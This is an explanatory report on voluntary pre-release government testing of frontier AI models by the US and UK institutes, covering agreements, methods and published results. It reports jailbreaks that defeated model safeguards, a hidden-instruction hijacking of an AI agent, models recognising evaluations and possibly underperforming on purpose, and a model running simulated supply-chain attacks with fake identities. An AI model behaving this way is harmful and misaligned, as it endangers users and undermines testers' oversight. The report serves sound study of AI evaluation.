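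The UK government published a memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025, but it mostly concerned investment and the use of AI in Britain and was not a testing agreement. Under its section on technical information, the two sides "may" expand OpenAI's "existing partnership" with the UK institute, including through a new programme for sharing technical information. The section did not set out the terms of that partnership or promise access before release. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and OpenAI described its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore".

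The companies gave the UK institute more than these documents required. In September 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had provided "in-depth model access", including tools and details of safeguards that were not public. This is better evidence of cooperation than the OpenAI memorandum, and it is closer to what the Seoul signatories promised because the companies shared information that outsiders did not have.

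Microsoft's position is clearer because it announced its American and British agreements together in May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes different work under each. With the US center, Microsoft would develop better methods for adversarial testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a system. This work would produce shared datasets and procedures. With the UK institute, it would study how to evaluate dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. Microsoft wrote of collaborating to test its frontier models but did not specify that either institute would get them before release, though NIST specified that the US center would.

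Press reports did not clearly distinguish the US and UK arrangements. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that xAI had agreed to pre-deployment tests by both institutes. NIST announced an agreement between xAI and the US center, and Microsoft announced its own agreements with both institutes, but neither announcement mentioned an agreement between xAI and the UK.

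In April 2024 the British technology secretary and the American commerce secretary signed a memorandum for their institutes to cooperate on testing, standards and research. The memorandum is between governments, so signing with one institute does not oblige a company to do anything for the other, though the partnership makes it easy to assume otherwise.

| Company | Arrangement with the US institute | Arrangement with the UK institute or government |
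|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Memorandum of August 2024, with new terms by May 2026 | Promise of "early or priority access", June 2023; memorandum with the UK government |
| OpenAI | Memorandum of August 2024, with new terms by May 2026 | Promise of "early or priority access", June 2023; memorandum with the UK government, July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Agreement of May 2026 | Promise of "early or priority access", June 2023; memorandum with the UK government |
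| Microsoft | Agreement of May 2026 | Agreement of May 2026 |
| xAI | Agreement of May 2026 | No known agreement |

### The change of administration

The American agreements could easily have lapsed in early 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. The institute's staff were not invited to the summit. A week later, Axios (2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of probationary employees, who are generally recent hires. Fortune (2025) noted that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent leader, because Kelly had already announced her departure and the head of NIST had also left.

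The institute fared better than these reports suggested it would. Reich said in March that, as far as he knew, the feared dismissals had not happened and most of the staff hired under Biden still worked there. The few departures he knew of were voluntary.

When the administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept testing but justified it differently. He said the center would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while making sure that the systems met national security standards (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). An evaluator that must also promote the industry has some reason to avoid embarrassing it. But companies may also be more willing to show unreleased products to an office meant to help them succeed.

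The center also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. This became public on 5 May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* mentioned that earlier partnerships now reflected Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson as saying that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". NIST did not explain which terms had changed or when, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now owed the government more access than in 2024, or less.

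### The agreements of May 2026

NIST announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements with the center. The agreements provide for evaluations before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST also said that they "support information-sharing", but did not specify who would share what. Its 2024 announcement did not include that phrase.

NIST described the government's side of the arrangement in more detail than it had in 2024. Companies frequently gave the center models with some or all of their safeguards removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

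The official purpose of the agreements changed considerably between the two announcements. In 2024 NIST presented them as a way to advance the science of AI safety across "a range of risk areas". The 2026 announcement does not contain the word "safety". In it, NIST wrote about national security, AI security and measurement, and about giving the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Comparing American models with Chinese ones may be useful to officials, but it has little to do with a pledge to share information about risks.

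The 2026 announcement also did not mention the UK institute or the voluntary commitments, which NIST had linked to access in 2024. Cooperation with Britain had not ended, however. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* on technology with the UK, the two governments said they would develop the institutes' partnership to "promote secure AI innovation". Like the announcement, the memorandum emphasised security and standards instead of safety. The institutes would improve their understanding of the most advanced models, exchange staff, and work on standards and metrology, the science of measurement.

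The work has changed less than the new vocabulary suggests. In July 2024 Kelly was already giving risks to national security and public safety as the reason for government testing, and she wanted her institute to produce a "gold standard" for the industry. Much of the center's work in 2026 would have been familiar to a company that had agreed in 2024 to tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The change could matter more for risks that do not fit easily under national security, such as models that manipulate vulnerable users or deceive the people they work for. Those risks fall within the "dangerous" or "emergent" capabilities covered by the White House pledge, but nothing in the 2026 announcement suggests that the center will look for them.

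Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its own announcement of the three agreements from its website, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026). Officials did not explain the deletion. There is no sign that they cancelled the agreements, and NIST's version of the announcement gives the terms described above.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second voluntary route to early access. The order encourages companies to give the government such access but expressly rejects any licensing system, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained. Officials had until 1 August to design a framework under which the government could have a model for up to 30 days before its release to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote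 Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

This specified a length for early access, which neither NIST announcement had done. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave officials two days would be within the limit. The period also ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Officials finished the framework in August, but the White House had not published it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

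### What each side gained

Reich argues that the voluntary framework served the companies' own interest. That argument fits August 2024 better than the preceding spring, when OpenAI and Anthropic kept the UK institute waiting. They would have had little reason to do so if the benefits had been obvious.

Companies may have signed partly because the testers had become more useful. By July 2024 Kelly's head of safety was Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training models on human judgements. She could also call on experts in the defence and intelligence agencies, which know things about weapons programmes and foreign hackers that a company cannot easily find out for itself. Microsoft gave this as a reason for signing, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, also pointed to the institutes' access to national security information that companies lack.

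Reich's point about protection from liability is weaker than it appears, because government testing protects a company only if the company acts on what the testers find. Neither institute certifies models as safe, so showing that one of them had run tests would not prove much in court. If the testers had warned of the danger and the company had ignored them, their report would be strong evidence against the company.

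Companies may also have hoped that voluntary testing would prevent compulsory rules. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, interpreted OpenAI's and Anthropic's closer relations with the testing bodies this way. The May 2026 agreements became public a day after reports that the administration was considering government clearance of new models before release. The talks had presumably begun before those reports, but pressure for stricter rules had been building.

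Governments did hold back from regulating, but it is hard to show that voluntary testing was the cause. In September 2026 the US vice president was still promoting cooperation with AI companies rather than regulation when he presented a new industry accord (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

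Signing an access agreement did not protect companies from other parts of the government. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though Anthropic had been one of the first two companies to sign with the department's testing center. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. It said the findings had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and others with influence over the president had made among themselves.

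The governments gained knowledge that they could not otherwise have had, at very little cost. Before 2023 no American or British official could routinely test an unreleased frontier model, and by May 2026 the American center had done so dozens of times. But the governments did not gain a right to information, or any assurance that access would continue once it stopped suiting the companies. Anthropic broke no agreement that has been made public when it declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute in September 2026.

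## What a government test before release involves

In a test before release, the company gives the institute a version of the model, the institute tests it and reports the results to the company, and the company then decides whether to release the model. How much the government learns depends on which version the institute gets, how long it has to test it, and what else the company chooses to share.

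### The company provides a model

In its early tests, the UK institute sent questions to models running on the companies' computers, much as a customer would. British officials had requested the model weights in 2023, which would have let them run a model on secure government machines and ask it about nuclear secrets or bioweapons without the company seeing the questions.

The companies had several reasons to refuse the request for their models' weights, according to TIME. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. A company that gave its weights to one government would find it harder to refuse another, democratic or not. Officials soon realised that a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

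The UK institute's request for model weights was at least premature, because in January 2025 it still lacked the expertise and equipment to examine them for dangers, and most of the few people who knew how worked for the companies. But the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that it would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed weights in future.

When tests ran on a company's computers, the company could watch them and learn the questions. Some researchers worried that it might then adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and the institute agreed not to type classified information into the models. Outsiders cannot easily check that a company keeps no logs. Keeping no logs also has a drawback for safety, because the company learns about failures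 in these tests only from what the institute reports.

Testers cannot use classified information, so they ask about harmless substitutes. Irving argued, for example, that a model that can design advanced experiments with a harmless virus can do the same with a dangerous one. This is reasonable for laboratory technique, much of which carries over from one virus to another, but less so for knowledge specific to one weapon. Substitutes also reveal little about safeguards, since a filter that blocks questions about a dangerous virus may allow questions about a harmless one. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post about its first year of testing, acknowledges that staff had to check with experts whether each substitute was fair.

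Classified testing may have offered the US institute a way round the problem. In October 2024 the Biden administration told the institute to work with the National Security Agency on classified evaluations, and the agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified settings.

Besides access to the model, UK AISI wanted regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, who know best how to get strong performance out of it. It also wanted the results of the company's internal tests, to help it interpret its own findings. Sharing those results is the part of the exchange closest to the White House pledge, because the government would learn what the company already knew. UK AISI listed the results among the things testers need, but did not report that companies had agreed to provide them.

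A company can also provide a model that differs from the one it later releases, because training often continues until shortly before launch and the company may add safeguards at the last moment. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions that resemble the final one. That would give testers more time, but they would need a way to tell whether the two models were similar enough, and UK AISI called this an open scientific question.

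### The institute runs its tests

UK staff try to finish much of their work before the model arrives. They write down their methods and scoring rules and draft the report, so that they can start testing immediately. They give each company and each exercise a code name, and share the details only with people who need them.

The length of the tests depends on what staff find. UK AISI described a system of tiers that it was still developing:

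| Tier | What staff do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated questions and tasks across many subjects | A few days to run; one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to bring out the model's abilities, new attacks on its safeguards, some red-teaming by experts | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full red-teaming by experts, and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people with a task | Several weeks |

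A worrying result in one tier is supposed to lead to further testing in the next. If a company gives the institute access two weeks before release, staff can finish the automated tests but may have no time to follow up on the results. The automated tests are also the least reliable, and UK AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone.

Many of the tests treat the model as an agent, a system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it has done so far. The model outputs an action, such as a command to type into a computer. The software carries it out on a sealed-off virtual machine, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model for the next action. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches a limit on time or messages. In a "capture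 the flag" task, a common kind of hacking exercise, the model succeeds if it finds a string of characters hidden in a target computer.

Models often fail for mundane reasons, such as a faulty tool or an ambiguous instruction. In their joint tests, the two institutes therefore ran practice tasks and fixed the problems they found in the results before running the full set. They kept the practice tasks separate from the scored ones, so that tuning the software would not inflate the scores.

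In their joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) disclosed some remaining faults in the testing. UK staff had not attempted some tasks the intended number of times, and might have counted some technical failures as failures of the model. Errors like these usually make a model look weaker than it is, so testers are more likely to miss a real danger than to report a false one.

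### The results go back and the company decides

In both joint tests of 2024, the institutes shared their initial findings with the company before it released the model. They published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release, and their report on OpenAI's o1 thirteen days after. At release, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* stated that a joint test had taken place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also mentioned the o1 test, but noted that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report".

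The company may not learn everything either. UK AISI wanted companies to trust its results and fix the problems it found, but it did not want to have to reveal its full methods. It was also still working out how to tell developers about findings that touched on national security. A company might therefore learn that its model gives dangerous help but not which questions prompted it, which would make the problem harder to fix.

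The institute has no part in the decision to release, and a company can release a model despite a poor test result. Anthropic, for example, released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet although both institutes had routinely got past the safeguards they tested. That does not mean Anthropic ignored the findings. Other companies' models had the same weakness, and the institutes found only modest abilities in the areas where they published results.

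### What testers cannot see

Without the weights, testers can observe what a model writes but not the computation that produces it. They cannot search the network for signs of an ability the model is not showing, or retrain it freely to bring that ability out. Companies can provide part of this access by letting testers fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) through an interface that keeps the weights hidden, an option UK AISI asked for. Irving thought some of the experiments needed for greater confidence could be done only inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had in early 2025.

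Without access to the training data, testers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer. Many of the institutes' tasks came from public competitions whose solutions are online. UK staff also wrote private tasks, partly to avoid this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse on those than on the public tasks, which could mean that it had seen some of the public answers. However, the private tasks were few and also differed from the public ones, so US AISI and UK AISI could not tell whether this was the reason. Access to the training data might have allowed them to find out.

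If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers do not know whether it could have done so, and a user who later defeats the safeguards will find out before they do. UK AISI therefore considered it important to have access to a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, as well as the version meant for the public.

It is not clear how often the institutes had a helpful-only version of a model in 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the UK institute had received only very shallow access to the first version of that model, released in June. The post reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and that Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. This argument relies on what Anthropic did not say, but it is plausible. By October, Anthropic had given the US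 institute a helpful-only version of the upgraded model. The institute's staff reported using it to grade answers that an ordinary model might have refused to read, but did not report using it to test for dangerous abilities. By 2026, according to NIST, companies frequently removed safeguards for the American testers.

The institutes had limited time for these tests. They tried one basic design of agent, with fixed limits on attempts and messages, and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. After a release, thousands of people can spend months finding better methods.

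### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024

The institutes tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four fields: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests. They compared the model with its predecessor from June and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, o1-preview, an early version of o1.

In biology, the US institute used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical research. The five sets contain 1,166 questions about subjects such as DNA sequences, laboratory protocols and figures in scientific papers. For two of the sets, staff also gave Claude software for analysing DNA. Claude did much worse than human experts on protocols, figures and cloning procedures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had the software. The questions covered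 ordinary research, and both institutes acknowledged that the published work had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. The UK institute withheld its own biology results.

To test hacking ability, the US institute gave Claude 40 public capture-the-flag challenges from a collection called Cybench. Staff allowed it ten attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Claude solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best comparison model.

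The UK institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and graded them by the skill a person would need. Claude solved 90% of those suited to a technically minded non-expert, compared with 82% for its predecessor, and 36% of those for an "apprentice" with one to three years in cybersecurity, compared with 29%. Claude failed all eight tasks that involved planning and carrying out attacks and required at least an apprentice's skill.

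UK experts also worked alongside the model to see how much help it needed. In one task with three weaknesses to exploit, it consistently found two, but could not exploit the third even with hints.

UK staff had identified nine areas of hacking skill but did not test three of them, including knowledge of critical national infrastructure, such as the water utility in the Larkfield example. The hardest tasks were at the level of a human expert, below that of a state's hackers.

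For AI development, the US institute set nine tasks in which the model had to improve another AI model's quality or speed. Claude averaged 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 0% is the starting point and 100% is the best human result. The UK institute used 14 groups of tasks. Claude completed 66% of the software engineering tasks, against 64% for its predecessor, and 47% of the general reasoning tasks, against 35% for GPT-4o. TIME later reported that the institutes had found this Claude better than any other model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. Claude did have the highest averages, but its lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant in the US tests and was two percentage points in the UK software engineering tests.

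The clearest results concerned safeguards. UK staff reused an attack they had developed against the previous Claude model, without changing it. The new model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests on the first attempt and 98% within five. The attack did not make the model less capable, since its score on difficult science questions fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%.

A simple template also raised the share of harmful tasks that Claude, acting as an agent, agreed to do from 13% to 84%. The US institute tried four attacks and had an AI grader score the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). With no attack, 98% of answers scored 1, but with each attack at least half scored 4 or 5.

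Under one other public attack, the new model complied with 19% of requests within 20 tries, down from 53% for the old model. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and US AISI and UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person. Their shorter public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, also notes that companies have other defences besides those built into a model.

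### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 on biology, hacking and AI development, but did not test its safeguards. The early version they used lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the released product.

The early version also often made errors when using tools or formatting its answers, so staff had to build in ways for it to recover. In one set of tasks that required working with unreliable tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time and the older o1-preview 73%. These faults may explain much of that gap. UK staff concluded that they could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time they had.

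The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On most tests, o1 did about as well as the best of these models. It did better on the American hacking challenges, solving 45% of them compared with 35% for the next best model. It also solved three cryptography problems in that set that no other model solved.

In biology, the model scored below human experts on four of the five question sets and about the same as them on the fifth, which involved tables. But when staff used its most frequent answer from 20 attempts, it matched the experts on cloning procedures. American staff also rewrote 200 of the multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce the answer itself. Its scores generally fell, so it had probably been getting some questions right by eliminating wrong options.

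More US agencies took part this time. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Some of these experts read records of what the model had done, so at least two security agencies learned about an unreleased model directly.

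| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
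| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Small differences in these scores mean little. The margin of error on o1's 45% was eight points either way. The upgraded Claude was tested again as a comparison for o1, and its scores changed although it was essentially the same model. It solved 36% of the UK's apprentice-level tasks in November and 46% in December, while its US score for improving AI models fell from 57% to 49%. The institutes had changed the sets of tasks and some of the limits on attempts between the two tests.

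The o1 report also contains a mistake. Its opening summary of the hacking results gives o1 46% on the apprentice-level tasks, while the detailed results and the public overview both give 36%. Neither figure would change the conclusion that o1 was no better than Claude at this level, but the mistake reflects how quickly the staff were working.

In both reports, the institutes called their findings preliminary and partial and warned against treating them as a judgement on whether the model was safe or fit for release.

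### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026

Two years later the UK institute was setting much harder tests. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers one simulated company network, called Zero Energy. Staff reviewed the network's security design and chose not to plant a way in, so a model had to find its own route. They tested three OpenAI models with cyber safeguards switched off.

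GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The conditions favoured the models because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them more access at the start than the institute had intended. The public versions, with safeguards on, should also be harder to use this way. Even so, the models have improved greatly since 2024, when the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not complete any of the apprentice-level tasks in planning and carrying out an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra carried out a whole attack on a hardened network every time.

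The UK institute published this report after release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying users, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. UK AISI's abstract does not date the runs, so some may have taken place before release. However, the abstract does not identify the work as a pre-deployment test, and it would be wrong to count it as one.

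The results could still help the government respond. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reacted by urging organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. That public warning came about three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Published results now cover fewer fields in more detail. In 2024 readers could compare models across three or four fields, sometimes task by task. The December 2026 paper covers one field and one network, in a far more realistic exercise. The institute has also published tests of how models tend to behave. In September it found that GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*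 (Constantin, 2026) describes the model creating fake identities and adding malicious code to simulated open-source projects, without touching any real systems.

### Why a test cannot certify safety

A model that fails a task every time it is tested may still be able to do it, whereas one success is enough to prove that it can. If a model fails in ten independent attempts, its chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that chance would fail all ten about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Of the three cryptography problems that only o1 solved, it solved one in just one attempt out of ten, so testers who had stopped earlier might have recorded a failure.

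More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the same task, tools and instructions. They would not show what a cleverer user could achieve, or what the model could do in an untested field. Irving told TIME that the science was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. UK AISI gave the same reason for not treating its tests as certification. An institute can therefore give a company good grounds to delay a release, but much weaker grounds to go ahead with one.

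A clean result is even weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In 2024 UK AISI was already concerned that people might manipulate future models to fail particular tests. By late 2026 models often suspected they were being tested without anyone having made them do so. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but testers can no longer assume it would behave the same way with real users.

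Whether a model recognises a test matters most for tests of conduct. If GPT-6 Astra had recognised the September simulations as artificial, it might have attacked more freely than it would in real life, or held back, and the 29.2% figure would be too high or too low, with no easy way to determine which. In tests of ability, recognising the test can only lower the result. A model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do, but it cannot fake a break-in it is unable to carry out, so the Zero Energy result stands whether or not GPT-6.2 Astra knew the network was a simulation.

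## Which companies gave access, and to which models

The public evidence of access before release covers about a dozen named models, nearly all from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is scattered across system cards, company blog posts, occasional reports by the institutes and insiders' comments to journalists. These sources often leave out the date of access or the model version.

The record is incomplete. TIME reported that the UK institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch. The American center counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Those totals include models that were already public, and an institute can evaluate one model several times, so they don't show how many unreleased models are missing from the record.

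### The first cases

In the earliest known case, the UK institute tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, according to three anonymous sources with knowledge of the matter who spoke to TIME. Two of them said the test found no significant new risks. Gemini Ultra is probably the unnamed model in the institute's May 2024 progress report, because Google opened Ultra to the public that February, a month before the chancellor mentioned the test in the Budget.

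Anthropic was more open about the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released on 20 June 2024. According to its model card, quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the UK institute had tested a "near-final model". In *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, Hersey (2024) called this rare and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the institute models by then. If that is right, OpenAI had not given the institute any unreleased models in the year since it promised "early or priority access".

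The joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 remain the best documented cases, because the companies and both institutes confirmed them.

### OpenAI since 2025

OpenAI gave outside testers more than one version of o3, a model it released in April 2025. In its reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named both institutes and several private testers. It said testers had received early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and candidates for the final release. OpenAI did not specify which testers received which versions, so it is unclear whether either institute had a final candidate.

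Access in the summer of 2025 was deeper, and OpenAI described it in much more detail. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK staff began attacking its safeguards against biological misuse in May. They continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

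The two teams spoke roughly once a week. UK staff would report a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and UK staff would attack again. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities this way. OpenAI fixed some by changing its software and others by retraining its filters.

This is probably the best public example of a government body making a product safer before people could use it. The details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the work favourably, but the UK AI Security Institute welcomed OpenAI's post, and NIST (2025) credited the American center's research with "concrete security improvements". OpenAI deliberately did not tie the work to any one launch, so it is hard to place in a list of models.

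The US center had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, but they attacked it only after its release. They found two new weaknesses and combined them with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take control of an AI agent. About half the time, this let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of hearing about them.

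Both institutes tested whether GPT-5 could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and both tested its safeguards. A comparison of companies published by the Future of Life Institute in November 2025 found that no outside evaluator had continuous access to GPT-5 for more than three weeks before release. It also found that the outside tests ended after OpenAI had deployed the model widely among its own staff. If GPT-5 had been dangerous in the way Larkfield's model was, OpenAI could have been using it for some time before any government tester finished.

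OpenAI's public statements about its 2026 models are much shorter. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that the company had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026, *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had gone through the "standard testing process together with the government" and that the government had not asked for any changes.

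The government had a larger effect on GPT-5.6. In June 2026 OpenAI postponed the full public launch at the US government's request and released the model first to a small group of vetted partners, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Reuters linked the decision to growing concern in Washington about national security. Attributing the delay to a test result would require evidence that a test prompted the request.

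It is unclear whether OpenAI gave early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, its current leading model, because the UK institute's December report on the model's hacking ability may not describe a test done before release.

### Anthropic since 2025

Quartz reported that both institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before Anthropic deployed it in May 2025, and that the tests focused on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models is more than 120 pages long, and less than two of those pages cover assessments by outsiders.

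The UK institute looked for signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would act to preserve itself and checked whether the model noticed that it was being tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK institute received an early snapshot on 22 September 2025; Anthropic released the model a week later. The UK institute expects to need at least about a week to run, check and report even its automated tests. Anthropic tried to reproduce the outside testers' first findings and compared them with its own, which companies are not required to do.

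The UK institute continued to work with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from the institute's simulated networks, so the institute presumably had the model before its release. That summer, UK staff also tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had otherwise restricted to selected American organisations. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) contrasts this access with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 in September.

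The UK institute still had access after that refusal. In its December report on monitoring AI systems, the institute gave results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. An outsider who knew only what happened in September could easily have concluded that the UK had lost access to Anthropic's models.

### Google and the Gemini 2.5 Pro case

Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental", on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as better than its rivals by "meaningful margins". Within days Google had made it available to hundreds of millions of free users, TIME reported, but had not published a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card.

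On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, gave TechCrunch a reason for the delay. She said Google released experimental models in a limited way to get feedback, and would publish a model card when the model was ready for full production. That policy would be reasonable for a small trial, but anyone could use this model for free.

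Fortune also asked whether the UK or US institute had tested the model, and Google did not answer. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, noted that Google had given the UK institute access to earlier generations of Gemini. They suggested that Google's failure to answer might itself break the Seoul pledge to explain how governments take part in assessing risk.

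The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six or eight pages long, depending on the account, and did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. The document reported "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in hacking and other areas, and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report in June did not name them either, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing from a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

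#### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August PauseAI's British branch published an open letter signed by 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. The signatories accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and of breaching the trust of governments and the public. They objected that the model card was late and thin and that Google refused to confirm whether government bodies had tested the model. They said the "experimental" label was no excuse.

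The letter asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports, and to name every government agency and outside tester involved, with the dates of their tests. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Google's reply that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. Google added that its models went through safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

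That statement suggests that the UK institute tested the model before its release, but Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after 25 March. Google also named three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Neither statement mentioned the US institute.

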